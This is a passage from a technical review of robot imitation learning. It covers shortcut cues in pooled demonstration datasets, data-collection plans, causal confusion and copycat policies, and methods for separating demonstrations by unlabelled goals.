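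In one experiment, adding viewpoints lowered MiniVLA's success on swapped pairs. The policy had some success when the ten tasks shared two viewpoints, but none when Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints to ten by giving each task its own. The policy had needed the instruction to choose among the five tasks at each viewpoint, but now the camera angle alone identified the task. The mutual information between viewpoint and task rose from 1 bit to log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and the normalised value rose from 0.46 to 1. The ten viewpoints would have helped if every task had appeared from all of them.

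### Bridge data on a real robot

Xing and colleagues also fine-tuned π₀ on a real robot arm with two cameras. They recorded 20 demonstrations of the arm putting a tissue bag on a plate, using only the left camera, and 20 of it putting a snack bag there, using only the right camera. Both bags were on the table every time. When they swapped the cameras, the robot often picked up the bag paired with that camera in the demonstrations instead of the one named in the instruction.

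They tried two remedies. First, they added demonstrations with a third object, seen from both cameras, to link the two sources. Second, they used ZeroNVS, an image-generating model, to redraw every training image from the other camera's position.

| Training data | Shortcut score | OOD success |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Third object added, seen from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
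| Synthetic images from the other camera added | 0.15 | 0.55 |

A bridge lowers the mutual information more when it makes up a larger share of the runs. If the third object makes up half of each camera's runs, the entropy of the camera is 1 bit and the entropy of the object is 1.5 bits. The object identifies the camera in half of all runs and gives no information about it in the other half, so the mutual information falls from 1 bit to 0.5. The normalised value falls from 1 to 2 × 0.5/2.5 = 0.4. If each object gets a third of the runs instead, the mutual information is 0.67 bits and the normalised value is 0.52.

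Even with the bridge, a policy could still use the shortcut in some cases. It could follow the instruction when it mentions the third object, otherwise pick up whichever bag went with the camera, and still fit every demonstration. The real robot evidently learned something closer to the simpler rule of always following the instruction. To make that outcome reliable, a developer should also record some runs of the snack bag from the left camera and the tissue bag from the right, because a policy that chose the bag by camera would get those wrong.

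Synthetic viewpoints did slightly worse than the bridge (0.55 against 0.75), although in principle they should do better, because every object then appears from both cameras and the mutual information is zero. Perhaps the generated images contain errors, or the difference may be chance. With ten trials per condition, the gap is about four trials out of 20. Both remedies are clearly better than the baseline, which scored 0.2.

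Editing the objects in existing images is another way to create missing combinations. Xing and colleagues' program cuts the target object out of each image, fills in the background, pastes a different object in its place, and puts the original object back somewhere else as a distractor. They tested this on a real robot that had seen a banana only from the left camera on a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon only from the right camera on a bare table. The edited images reduced the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25. In the SIMPLER simulator, the score fell only from 1.0 to 0.68. The researchers did not report success rates for this method, so the robot may have become better at reaching for the right object without becoming better at completing the task.

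Xing and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. They showed that policies trained on Open X-Embodiment take shortcuts, but not which cues those policies use. Their measure of diversity covers how scenes look but not other factors, such as how widely object positions vary. They have not tried image editing on close to a million runs, and their real-robot experiments involved few objects and short tasks. They also point out that the developers of two strong policies, π₀.₅ and Gemini Robotics, largely avoided Open X-Embodiment and collected data by fixing some factors and systematically varying others. This fits their account, but those developers made many other choices that could explain why the policies perform well.

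### Cameras, object positions and robot bodies

Later experiments show that a developer has to consider each factor separately. In *The Moving Eye*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used one robot arm to put pens in a holder and a second to carry the camera. They first recorded runs in groups of five, changing the camera position between groups and keeping the holder fixed within each group. Varying the camera position did not teach the policy trained on these runs to look for the holder. It succeeded in 95% of trials with the holder in its usual place and in 72% after they moved the holder by its own width.

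Tang and colleagues then trained a policy on data with varied holder positions and a camera that moved during a quarter of the runs. It succeeded in 92% and 91% of trials. Because they changed two things at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from moving the camera. In a separate comparison on trials with a moving camera, policies trained only on moving-camera runs succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 81% for varied but stationary cameras and 89% for a mixture of the two. Too much variation within a run apparently makes learning harder. The best ratio of moving to stationary runs ranged from 1:1 to 1:11, depending on the model.

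Their most useful result for a company with a limited budget concerns five other objects, including a watch and a roll of tape, which they had recorded with a single fixed camera. A policy trained on 2,400 of these runs succeeded in 43% of trials with a moving camera. When they replaced half of the runs with pen runs from varied cameras, success rose to 83%, without anyone having to record the other objects again from new angles.

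A new robot body is a harder case because it changes the right action as well as the image. In *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (Yang, Finn and Sadigh, 2026), a VLA learned from 50 demonstrations on a new robot plus data from other robots. Adding more varied cameras and scenes to the other robots' data steadily improved results, but adding more kinds of arm and gripper raised success only from 42% to 44%. When the robot's body changed, it helped to have paired data, in which two robots do the same task in the same scene, with the same objects and closely matching movements. Paired data outperformed unpaired data by an average of 23 percentage points in this case. On real robots, a mixture that included pairs increased success by 22.5% on average compared with large unpaired datasets.

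### How many goals and combinations to cover

Even when sources share goals, people collecting demonstrations still have to decide how many different goals to cover. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021), which introduced one of the algorithms used in the maze experiments, reported an early result. The test used a simulated arm that has to reach a target, which moves to a new random position in every episode. Each expert demonstrated reaching a different target. The table gives the average reward over 100 episodes with different targets. The experts averaged about 990.

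| Experts, each with a different target | Expert data only | Expert data and practice in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 271 |
| 5 | 120 | 485 |
| 10 | 211 | 545 |
| 20 | 325 | 735 |
| 50 | not reported | 926 |

With 50 experts, BC averaged 325 and GAIL 440. The learner gained little from one or even five targets about how to reach others unless it could practise, and even with practice it needed dozens to approach the experts. The number of demonstrations rose with the number of targets, so the test can't separate the benefit of more goals from that of more data. Because the learner was meant to connect each target with the behaviour it called for, the result is about covering many goals and provides little evidence about goals that the robot has no way of knowing.

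Recording every goal in every setting quickly becomes impractical. Five factors with four values each give 1,024 combinations. In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared plans that cover fewer combinations. They had a real robot put a fork in a container, and between demonstrations they varied the fork, its position, the container, the table height and the table's surface. An "L" plan changes one factor at a time from a base setting, keeping the others at their base values. It needs only 16 settings, and the researchers recorded ten demonstrations in each.

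The L policy succeeded in 59 of 90 new combinations of two changes when it also trained on BridgeData V2, a large existing robot dataset, and in 28 without that dataset. A policy trained on BridgeData V2 and 160 demonstrations from only the basic setting succeeded in 22. New forks combined well with every other change, with eight successes in nine trials for each pair. Fork position and table height combined worst, with two successes in nine, probably because each affects how the arm has to grasp the fork.

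A "stair" plan, like the L plan, changes one factor at a time, but it keeps the earlier changes, so it covers more varied combinations for the same effort. In two kitchens that were not in the training data, the policy trained on stair data succeeded in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 24 for the policy trained on L data and 1 for the policy trained on data from the basic setting.

These plans work for varying the surroundings, but an L plan is risky for varying the goals. If the dishwasher is the basic destination, the company would record demonstrations with the rack only in the basic kitchen. Every other kitchen would appear only with the dishwasher, so the policy could again ignore the instruction in those kitchens.

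One of Gao and colleagues' simulated results is hard to reconcile with those of Xing and colleagues. A "diagonal" plan changes all the factors at once and never repeats a value. Each value of one factor therefore occurs with only one value of another, and the normalised mutual information is 1. With two factors, Gao and colleagues found that this plan did almost as well as recording every combination, so a perfect correlation doesn't always lead to a shortcut. The two studies used different models, tasks and cues, and neither shows which difference matters.

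Developers can also measure which factors need more data. In *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (Zha, Badithela and colleagues, 2025), the researchers removed all demonstrations that varied a given factor, or a pair of factors, and put them back in stages, training a new policy at each stage. They fitted a curve to the success rates, often from only four points, and extended it to predict how much additional demonstrations of that kind would help. In five simulated tasks, adding 100 demonstrations for the most promising pair of factors gave an average success rate of 67%, compared with 55% when the new demonstrations were spread evenly. On real robots, the method did up to 26% better than other ways of allocating new demonstrations. But the curves measure overall success in a chosen set of test conditions, so they can reveal a shortcut only if those conditions include new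 pairings of goals and surroundings.

### A collection plan

For each factor, the developer has to decide whether to cross it with the goal, let it overlap between sources, or fix it.

| Factor | What to do | In the mug example |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Cross it with everything the robot can see, in equal shares | Record both destinations in every setting |
| Factors that jointly change the movement | Cross them with each other | Combine every mug position with every counter height |
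| Appearance and camera position | Vary them along a stair | Change the kitchen, then the camera, then the lighting |
| The robot's body | Create overlap with paired runs | Repeat some runs with the second arm in the same kitchen |
| Sources that are already complete | Create overlap with bridge data | Ask each laboratory to record some of the others' destinations |
| Anything that will stay the same in use | Fix it | Use the same gripper throughout |

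Recording every goal in every setting takes fewer combinations than it may seem, because the settings don't have to cover every combination of surroundings. Suppose the company wants to cover two destinations, four kitchens, three camera heights and four kinds of mug. A complete grid has 96 combinations. A stair, which changes one factor at a time, covers the kitchens, camera heights and mugs in nine settings, and recording both destinations in each makes 18 combinations. The surroundings remain partly correlated with each other, but they don't predict the destination.

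It is best to record both destinations from the same starting position. *HapTile* (2026), a dataset of tasks that depend on touch, gives each task two possible end states and uses the instruction to choose between them. The first image then doesn't help predict the goal, so the policy has to use the instruction.

The same applies to the experts. If Ines records only the dishwasher and Tom only the rack, the policy can learn to infer the goal from their habits, for example if Tom always parks the arm on the left before he starts. Each of them should record both destinations, even though this means assigning them goals they would not have chosen.

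After pooling the data, the developer should again count the runs for every pair of goal and surroundings, because sources that contribute different numbers of runs can reintroduce a correlation between the two that no single source contains. Pairs with no runs are the ones to record next. If recording them is impossible, synthetic images can fill some gaps in viewpoint or object, but they cannot supply a movement that no expert has demonstrated.

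## Choosing what the policy sees: cues produced by the expert's own actions

An expert's current action is usually correlated with their previous one, even when a good collection plan has separated the goal from the colour of the counter. For example, a driver who is braking was usually braking a tenth of a second earlier. Past actions affect the robot's inputs, such as speeds, arm positions and indicator lights, so the developer has to decide which of these inputs the policy should receive.

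### The brake light

The best-known illustration comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two identical networks learn to drive from the same demonstrations. Both see the road, but the dashboard is masked for one of them. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both policies reach a low training loss, but only the policy without the dashboard drives well, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on. The researchers call this causal misidentification, meaning that the policy treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause.

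Suppose a recording has 1,000 steps and 20 red traffic lights, each lasting ten steps, and the driver brakes exactly when the traffic light is red. Each image shows the car's brake light, which is on if the driver braked at the previous step. A policy that brakes whenever the brake light is on gets the first step of every red light wrong, and also the first step after it, for a total of 40 errors and an accuracy of 96%. But when this policy drives, the brake light is off at the start, so the policy doesn't brake, the brake light stays off, and the car runs every red light.

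A policy that receives its own previous action can fail in the same way, by repeating what it just did. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and gives two conditions for it: consecutive actions are strongly correlated, and the past action is easy to recover from the observations. Removing past actions from the inputs may not help, because two successive camera images often reveal the action between them. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that policies commonly learn to recover past actions this way.

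De Haan and colleagues also cite results from a driving simulator based on the game GTA V, where two policies differed only in whether they received the car's past positions.

| Input | Held-out perplexity (lower is better) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without past positions | 0.989 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The policy with more information predicted the expert better and drove worse.

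### Searching for the inputs that matter

To find out which inputs a policy should use, de Haan and colleagues proposed a method with three steps:

1. Split the observation into separate factors. For images, they trained a β-VAE, a network that compresses each frame into a few numbers and reconstructs the frame from them, with a training objective that encourages each number to represent a different aspect of the scene. They used 30 numbers for two of their video games and 50 for a third.
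2. Train one policy for all possible sets of causes. A mask G contains a 1 for each factor the policy may use and a 0 for each of the others. For every training example, the program draws a random mask, sets the excluded factors to zero, and gives the network both the remaining factors and the mask. With 30 factors there are over a billion masks, far too many to train a policy for each.
3. Choose a mask by targeted intervention, either by acting in the environment or by querying the expert.

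In the first version of step 3, the program runs the policy for one episode with a sampled mask and records the total reward. A linear regression on all the episodes so far gives each factor a weight, and the program samples the next mask G with a probability proportional to exp(w·G), where w is the vector of weights. Factors that go with high rewards therefore appear more often, and at the end the program keeps the most likely mask. This method needs only one weight per factor, but it assumes that the factors' contributions to the reward add up. In the second version, the program finds the situations in which policies with different masks disagree most, asks the expert what to do there, and scores each mask by how well it predicts the answers.

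They tested the method on MountainCar (a weak car that must climb a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They added the expert's previous action to each observation, as an extra number or as a digit drawn on the screen. All policies had almost no error on held-out expert data, but policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those that didn't, or never performed as well. In Pong, adding the digit lowered both the held-out loss and the reward.

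Choosing the mask by acting recovered most of the lost reward on MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes. GAIL also succeeded on Hopper, but took about 1,500 episodes. On the Atari games Pong and UpNDown, the method did as well as a policy trained on compressed frames without the digit, although the compression lowered the reward somewhat. Expert queries helped on MountainCar and Hopper but not on the Atari games. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to earn similar rewards.

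The policy earned less reward when its inputs did not separate the factors. Mixing MountainCar's three inputs with a random rotation lowered the reward from −137 to −145 with 30 episodes of acting, and from −140 to −165 with 20 expert queries.

A simpler remedy is to hide the suspect input part of the time during training. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a driving system trained with the car's past positions removed from half of the examples. In de Haan and colleagues' tests, similar dropout helped on MountainCar and Hopper, though less than their own method did. It helped on only one of the three Atari games.

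The version that acts needs a reward signal, which ordinary imitation learning doesn't have. It also selects whatever inputs earn the most reward, so it would keep a useful input even if the expert never looked at it.

### Spencer and colleagues' reply

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argued in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that the brake-light failure is covariate shift made worse by feedback and has little to do with causality. The policy's actions change its next inputs, so one wrong decision to brake leads to another. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, the learner could observe every variable that mattered. The expert's action in a given situation is then the same whether the situation arose naturally or somebody set it up, and BC learns the right rule if it has enough varied data and a suitable network.

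In the braking example, a policy that watches the traffic light makes no errors on the recording, while one that watches the brake light makes 40, so the loss is lower for the right rule. The policy still goes wrong if the network has trouble recognising the traffic light, or if the data contain too few steps like the 40 that distinguish the two rules.

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes. As in the bounds for DAgger, ε is the error rate in training, T is the number of steps, and u is the largest loss a single mistake can cause. C is the largest ratio, across all situations, of the learner's visit frequency to the expert's.

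| Regime | Conditions | Bound on BC's extra cost | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The network can represent the expert's rule | Falls to zero as ε does | More demonstrations and a sufficiently flexible network |
| Goldilocks | The network can't represent the rule, but the expert sometimes visits every situation the learner reaches | TCuε, or T²ε if that is smaller | A simulator and the recorded demonstrations |
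| Hard | The network can't represent the rule, and the learner reaches situations the expert never visited | T²ε | An expert who answers queries during training |

They propose a family of algorithms called ALICE for the Goldilocks regime. The simplest one runs the current policy in a simulator, estimates how many times as often the policy encounters each demonstrated situation as the expert did, and retrains with the demonstrations weighted by that ratio. In the braking example, the expert encountered a red traffic light with the brake light off in 20 steps. A policy that never brakes encounters this situation in all 200 red steps, so those 20 expert steps get ten times their usual weight.

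With perfect ratios, ALICE's bound is Tuε. For T = 100, ε = 0.001, C = 5 and u = 1, the bound is 0.1 extra errors, compared with 0.5 for BC in the Goldilocks regime and 10 in the hard regime. If mistakes cannot be undone, u can be as large as T, and then the number of extra errors grows with T² even for DAgger.

Spencer and colleagues then trained plain BC on standard benchmarks using 25 expert runs per task, with and without the previous action as an input. The table gives average rewards.

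| Task | Expert | BC | BC with previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4515 | 4388 | 4338 |
| Walker2d | 5496 | 5349 | 4451 |
| Ant | 4186 | 3353 | 2919 |

On Hopper, BC without the previous action earned a reward of 3258, compared with the expert's 3554. Spencer and colleagues attribute the weak BC results in earlier work to poorer optimisation and less suitable networks. Adding the previous action did no harm on MountainCar, one of the tasks on which de Haan and colleagues had reported a failure. Average rewards were lower with it on Walker2d and Ant, but the results varied so much that the previous action may not be the reason. The experiments are also a weak test of ALICE, because BC left almost no room for improvement.

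### Where the two accounts disagree

If the learner can see everything relevant, the disagreement is partly about words. Under both accounts, the policy should respond to the traffic light, and held-out error would hide the failure. Under both, a hidden variable that affects the expert's actions can also cause failure however much data there is. The simplest version of ALICE would not help in that case, because reweighting the demonstrations can't correct for a hidden variable, as Tagor and colleagues proved.

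Spencer and colleagues predict that an extra input will stop doing harm given enough varied data and a better network, while de Haan and colleagues recommend finding the harmful input and removing it. The accounts also differ when the expert does use past actions, for example to steer smoothly. A search for true causes would then keep the previous action as an input, and the policy could still get stuck repeating its previous action.

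Recent experiments mostly support the prediction about data. For *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 policies with different amounts of history and data. On an easy lifting task, a longer history did no harm. On two harder tasks it lowered success when data were scarce, but the drop shrank as they added demonstrations, and on one of these tasks it was no longer statistically significant with the largest dataset. Results also depended on the network design, since one common design often failed badly with long histories while another worked well on the same data.

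More data of the usual kind may still lack the situations that the policy's mistakes create. In *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot has to enter a seven-digit password and remember how many buttons it has pressed. The researchers trained the image network to predict this number directly. Its predictions improved on expert runs, but on the policy's own runs accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. This looks like the hard regime, since even a perfectly chosen training target didn't prepare the network for the policy's own mistakes.

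Input choice also matters when a small network has to learn from a few hours of corrections. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction module to a robot policy whose weights stay fixed. The module learns the difference between a human operator's action and the policy's. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the policy alone succeeded in 57.5% of trials. Adding a module that didn't receive the policy's action raised success to 95%, while adding one that did lowered it to 40%. A module that receives the action can subtract it, and then has to learn the operator's whole action.

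Guo and colleagues say that no amount of data removes this shortcut. Their theorem shows that the module's problem becomes equivalent to ordinary BC. A large enough network could solve that problem with enough corrections, so the practical obstacles are the module's small size and the shortage of corrections. They regard the hazard as unsolved, whatever it is called.

### Causal masks for robot cameras

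The 2019 method needed separate factors, which are hard to extract from images of a robot's workspace. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried to do without them in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025). Their system, Causal-ACT, extends ACT (Action Chunking Transformer), which predicts a sequence of actions at a time. An ordinary image network turns each camera image into 153,600 numbers, and random masks switch off about half of them during training. The system then uses the same regression as de Haan and colleagues to select a final mask from 50 trial runs.

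In their simulated task, one robot arm picks up a red cube and hands it to another arm. During training, six irrelevant cubes lay in fixed positions on the tabletop, and the researchers removed them for the test. The table gives success rates averaged over three trained policies, with 50 trials each.

| Policy | Successful handovers without the irrelevant cubes |
|---|---|
| ACT | 23% |
| ACT, trained with varying numbers and positions of irrelevant cubes | 34% to 91% |
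| Causal-ACT with a random mask | 48% |
| Causal-ACT with the selected mask | 82% |

With the irrelevant cubes still present, ACT succeeded in 89% of trials and Causal-ACT in 96%. Varying the irrelevant cubes worked best when many training scenes had only a few of them, but it required extra demonstrations.

The improvement is large, but it isn't clear that Causal-ACT found the causes of the expert's actions. A random mask already doubled ACT's success, so part of the benefit comes from training with masks, which works much like dropout. Fifty runs are also far too few to estimate 153,600 separate weights. Chen and colleagues don't say whether the irrelevant cubes were on the table during those runs. If they weren't, the search had access to the test conditions. Their proof shows that the inputs can determine the action uniquely even when they influence each other, but it doesn't show that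 the search will find the right mask.

The irrelevant cubes also differ from a brake light in that they never moved during training, so they could hardly predict what the expert would do next. ACT may have failed simply because the image was unfamiliar, which is a context shift. Causal-ACT's success is encouraging for robots with cameras, but it doesn't show that the method stops a policy from copying past actions.

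### When past actions reveal the goal

If experts have different goals, their past actions are also evidence of what they want. Suppose Ines's and Tom's routes cross above the table, where Ines's arm is moving left and Tom's is moving right. A single image doesn't show the direction, but the previous action does, and in the demonstrations it always predicts the destination. A policy that sees neither the goal nor the previous action can only choose left or right at random, with equal probability, as at the fork. If it chooses again at each of five steps near the crossing, it picks the same direction all five times in only one run in 16.

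Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, say that history can reveal the expert's preferences, among other things. Their four real-robot tasks all require memory. In one, the robot replaces one mug with another and has to remember which is which. Policies with almost no history succeeded in 15% of trials on average, often because they replaced the wrong object or lost count. Standard policies with a longer history rarely succeeded on three of the tasks, mainly because they failed to grasp objects or placed them inaccurately. Deleting the history would therefore have replaced these failures with memory errors.

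Torne and colleagues kept the history and trained the policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones, which raised average success to 70%. The 2020 copycat paper, by contrast, trained its policy to discard the previous action. Both approaches can make sense, because policies differ in how much they rely on the past. Torne and colleagues found that older policies trained by regression depended on the previous action more than the expert did, while diffusion policies depended on it much less. Agarwal and colleagues later found that another step in the method, freezing the image network after training it on short histories, also contributed to the improvement.

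Removing history is safer if the policy receives the goal as an input. With a button for each destination, the policy no longer needs the previous action to tell Ines's route from Tom's, although the robot may still have to remember which mugs it has rinsed. Without a goal input, keeping the history doesn't fully solve the problem, because once the robot is in use, the past actions are its own and may reflect a wrong first guess about what the user wants.

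In BPP, a method from Mark and colleagues, a vision-language model picks out past images that show a relevant event, such as a button press, and the policy sees only these and the current view. On real robots, BPP's success rate was 70% higher than that of the best alternative they tested. In the mug example, the policy would still see an image of the user pointing at the rack, but not the arm's earlier movements. But somebody has to specify which events matter, and they may omit the only one that gives evidence of the goal.

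### Checks for a suspect input

A developer can use several checks to decide whether to keep an input:

- Train the policy again without the input, and compare both held-out error and success when the policy controls the robot. If error and success both rise, as in the GTA V results, the input was probably a spurious cue. If error rises and success falls, the policy needed it. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) reports that removing the robot's readings of its own position raised average success from 0% to 85% when heights changed, and from 6% to 64% after horizontal shifts. This required wide-angle cameras that showed everything relevant to the task, and a policy that output relative movements.
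- Measure how often "repeat the last action" is right on held-out data, and report the policy's error separately for the steps where the expert's action changes. In the braking example there are only 40 such steps in 1,000, but the policy that follows the brake light gets all of them wrong.
- Change the input and hold everything else fixed. If switching on the brake light in an image with a green traffic light makes the policy brake, it relies on the brake light.
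- Train a small network to predict each action from the previous one, separately for expert runs and for the policy's own runs. Torne and colleagues divide the prediction error on expert runs by the error on the policy's runs. A ratio above 1 suggests copying, and one below 1 suggests that the policy makes too little use of its past actions.
- Test whether the policy's internal features still reveal the goal, or the stage of the task, when the policy is in control. In Mark and colleagues' password task, a classifier's error was 7.2 times higher on the policy's runs than on expert runs when the policy predicted 10 actions at a time, and 2.9 times higher when it predicted 50.
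- Repeat the comparison with more demonstrations. If the harm from the input shrinks, collecting more data may be better than deleting something the policy could use.
- Count wrong destinations separately from dropped mugs, for each goal. If removing history reduces drops but sends more mugs to the wrong place, the history contained both a spurious cue and evidence of the goal.

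## Separating unlabelled demonstrations by goal

If nobody recorded the goals and the policy's inputs don't indicate them, a single policy has to fit every goal at once. Several methods avoid this by grouping the demonstrations without using labels and learning a separate behaviour for each group. However, the groups may not match the goals, because people with the same goal differ in speed, habits and skill.

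### Averaging, switching and dropping goals

Suppose a robot is heading straight for an obstacle. At this point half of the experts steered right, recorded as +1, and half steered left, recorded as −1. A policy trained with squared error outputs the single number a that minimises

½(a − 1)² + ½(a + 1)² = a² + 1

The minimum is at a = 0, so the robot drives into the obstacle that every expert avoided. An uneven mix only moves the average, so if 70% of the experts steered right, the policy outputs 0.4.

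A policy that outputs probabilities can represent both options, but it may switch between them during a run. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) reports this for GAIL in a driving simulator. A person had overtaken another car on the left in some runs and on the right in others. The GAIL policy overtook on the right and then suddenly swerved to the left. Li and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator, which classifies one observation-action pair at a time. The policy only had to match most of these pairs, which it could do without ever producing a complete run like the driver's.

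GAIL can also fail to learn one of the goals. *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues, 2017) trained it on demonstrations of a simulated arm reaching for two targets, and the learned policy reached only one.

### Giving the policy a code

The two teams proposed nearly the same remedy, giving the policy an extra input c, a code that stands for the expert's unrecorded goal or style (a latent intention). During training, InfoGAIL draws a code at random at the start of each run and keeps it fixed until the end.

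The extra input has no effect by itself. A policy that ignores the code and reproduces the mixture gets the same score from the discriminator as one that uses the code to pick a side. InfoGAIL therefore adds a third network, Q, which guesses the code from the behaviour, and rewards the policy when the guess is good. The full objective is

min over π and Q, max over D: E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] + E_E[log D(s, a)] − λ₁·L(π, Q) − λ₂·H(π)

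L(π, Q) = E[log Q(c | τ)] + H(c)

where τ is a run, E_π and E_E are averages over the policy's and the experts' behaviour, H is entropy, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Without the L term, this is the GAIL objective.

L cannot exceed the mutual information between the code and the run. With two equally likely codes, H(c) is 0.69 using natural logarithms. If the policy's behaviour doesn't depend on the code, Q can do no better than give each code a probability of 0.5, so log Q averages −0.69 and L is 0. If the code can be identified from every run, Q can give the correct code a probability of 1, which raises L to 0.69. In practice, Q takes single steps as input because processing whole runs of images would require too much computation.

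Hausman and colleagues reached the same objective by seeking a policy whose actions are varied when the code is unknown and predictable when it is known. They tested it on several simulated robots, after splitting the demonstrations into single steps and shuffling them so that nothing showed which steps belonged together. The table shows what the policies learned when the code had one value for each behaviour.

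| Demonstrated behaviours | Without the reward for recognisable codes | With it |
|---|---|---|
| An arm reaches for two targets | One target | Both targets |
| An arm reaches for four targets | Two targets | All four targets |
| A two-legged robot runs forwards, runs backwards or jumps | Jumping only | All three |
| A humanoid runs forwards, runs backwards or balances | Balancing only | All three, but running backwards less well |

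InfoGAIL separated overtaking on the left from overtaking on the right, with few exceptions. When Li and colleagues applied Q to the driver's recordings, it identified the correct side in 81.9% of steps, compared with 55.4% for k-means clustering and 90.8% for a network trained with labels. InfoGAIL also drove further than GAIL before crashing, but those tests used no latent code, so the improvement came from other changes to the training.

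The developer has to choose the number of codes and how often each occurs. If two codes are equally likely but the driver overtook on the left in 70% of runs, a policy that matches the data and always overtakes on the left under one code must also do so 40% of the time under the other.

Surplus codes can also lead the policy to learn differences that are not in the demonstrations. Hausman and colleagues trained a robot arm with two codes on demonstrations that all reached a single target in the same way. The arm reached the target under both codes but took a different path under each, because the training objective rewards any recognisable difference between codes.

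### Fitting a reward to each intention

Multi-intention inverse reinforcement learning sorts the demonstrations into groups and finds a reward that explains each group. It usually relies on expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps:

1. For each demonstration, compute how probable its actions are under each intention's current policy, and convert the results into a probability for each intention.
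2. Adjust each intention's reward so that a policy trained on it visits the same states as the demonstrations assigned to it, weighting each demonstration by its probability from step 1.

*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) traces this approach to a 2011 method by Monica Babes and colleagues, which requires the number of intentions to be specified in advance. In 2012, Jaedeug Choi and Kee-Eung Kim removed that requirement for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Bighashdel and colleagues extended this to rewards computed by a neural network.

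Their method lets the number of intentions grow through a Chinese restaurant process, named after customers who tend to join fuller tables but sometimes start a new one. Before its actions are considered, a demonstration has probability M_k/(M − 1 + α) of belonging to an existing intention k and probability α/(M − 1 + α) of belonging to a new one. M is the total number of demonstrations, M_k is the number of other demonstrations already assigned to intention k, and a larger α makes new intentions more likely.

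Suppose there are ten mug demonstrations. Six are already assigned to the dishwasher goal and three to the rack goal, and α is 1. The tenth has prior probabilities of 0.6 for the dishwasher, 0.3 for the rack and 0.1 for a new goal. If its actions have a probability of 0.001 under the dishwasher policy, 0.02 under the rack policy and 0.01 under a new policy, multiplying these by the priors and rescaling gives 0.08, 0.79 and 0.13. The tenth demonstration therefore probably belongs to the rack goal, even though more of the earlier ones were assigned to the dishwasher.

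Bighashdel and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid with one to six true rewards. Versions that fixed the number of intentions at two or five did worse when that number was too high or too low, while the adaptive versions were less sensitive to the true number. The same was true when they transferred the learned rewards to new random grids. The method needs a model of how the environment responds to actions and must repeatedly solve for every intention's policy, which is feasible in a grid but much harder in a more complex environment such as a kitchen.

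### One reward or several

InfoGAIL does not learn a separate reward for each intention. The discriminator doesn't receive the code, so it gives a movement towards the dishwasher the same score whether the code stands for the dishwasher or the rack. Only Q's part of the training signal depends on the code, and it rewards the policy for behaviour that lets Q identify the code, regardless of where the policy puts the mug.

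For this reason, Kobayashi, Horii and colleagues (2019), in *Situated GAIL*, argue that a code in the policy alone cannot represent several rewards. They give the code to the discriminator as well, and build the discriminator as

D(s, a, c) = exp f(s, a, c) / (exp f(s, a, c) + π(a | s, c))

so that the learned function f supplies a separate reward signal for each task. They tested this in a maze with two goals in opposite corners. Situated GAIL learned high values around the correct corner for each task, while InfoGAIL mixed the two up. A version of InfoGAIL with a similar discriminator, which still did not receive the code directly, reached about 70% of the expert's performance.

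Situated GAIL needs to know which task each demonstration belongs to, so it doesn't solve the problem of missing labels. That extra information may also explain part of its advantage over InfoGAIL. Hausman and colleagues' arm reached four different targets with a code in the policy alone, so this design limits the recovery of rewards more than the production of different behaviours.

### Intentions that change during a demonstration

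So far, each demonstration has had one intention from start to finish, but intentions can also change partway through. For example, someone clearing a table may go for the red mug first and the blue one next. *IDIL* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2024) handles this by learning both a policy π(a | s, x), which chooses an action given the state s and the current intention x, and a model ζ(x | s, x⁻), which gives the probability of each intention given the state and the previous intention x⁻.

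IDIL starts with a rough policy and a rough model of how intentions change, then repeats three steps. It finds the most likely sequence of intentions for each demonstration, updates the policy by treating those intentions as part of the recorded state, and then updates the model of how intentions change. Both updates use IQ-Learn, so IDIL must interact with the environment but doesn't need a discriminator. Seo and Unhelkar prove that, under certain conditions, no round moves the learned behaviour further from the estimated expert behaviour, but the procedure can still settle on a poor solution.

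In the main test, an agent has to visit several landmarks in any order. Two experts at the same spot may head in opposite directions, so position alone doesn't determine the action. The numbers in the table are rewards at the best point of training. The last row comes from people moving boxes with a robot teammate.

| Task | Expert | BC | IQ-Learn | IDIL | IDIL with 20% of runs labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
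| 2 landmarks | 15.2 | −8.7 | −2.6 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 3 landmarks | 22.3 | −7.1 | 6.1 | 20.6 | 22.3 |
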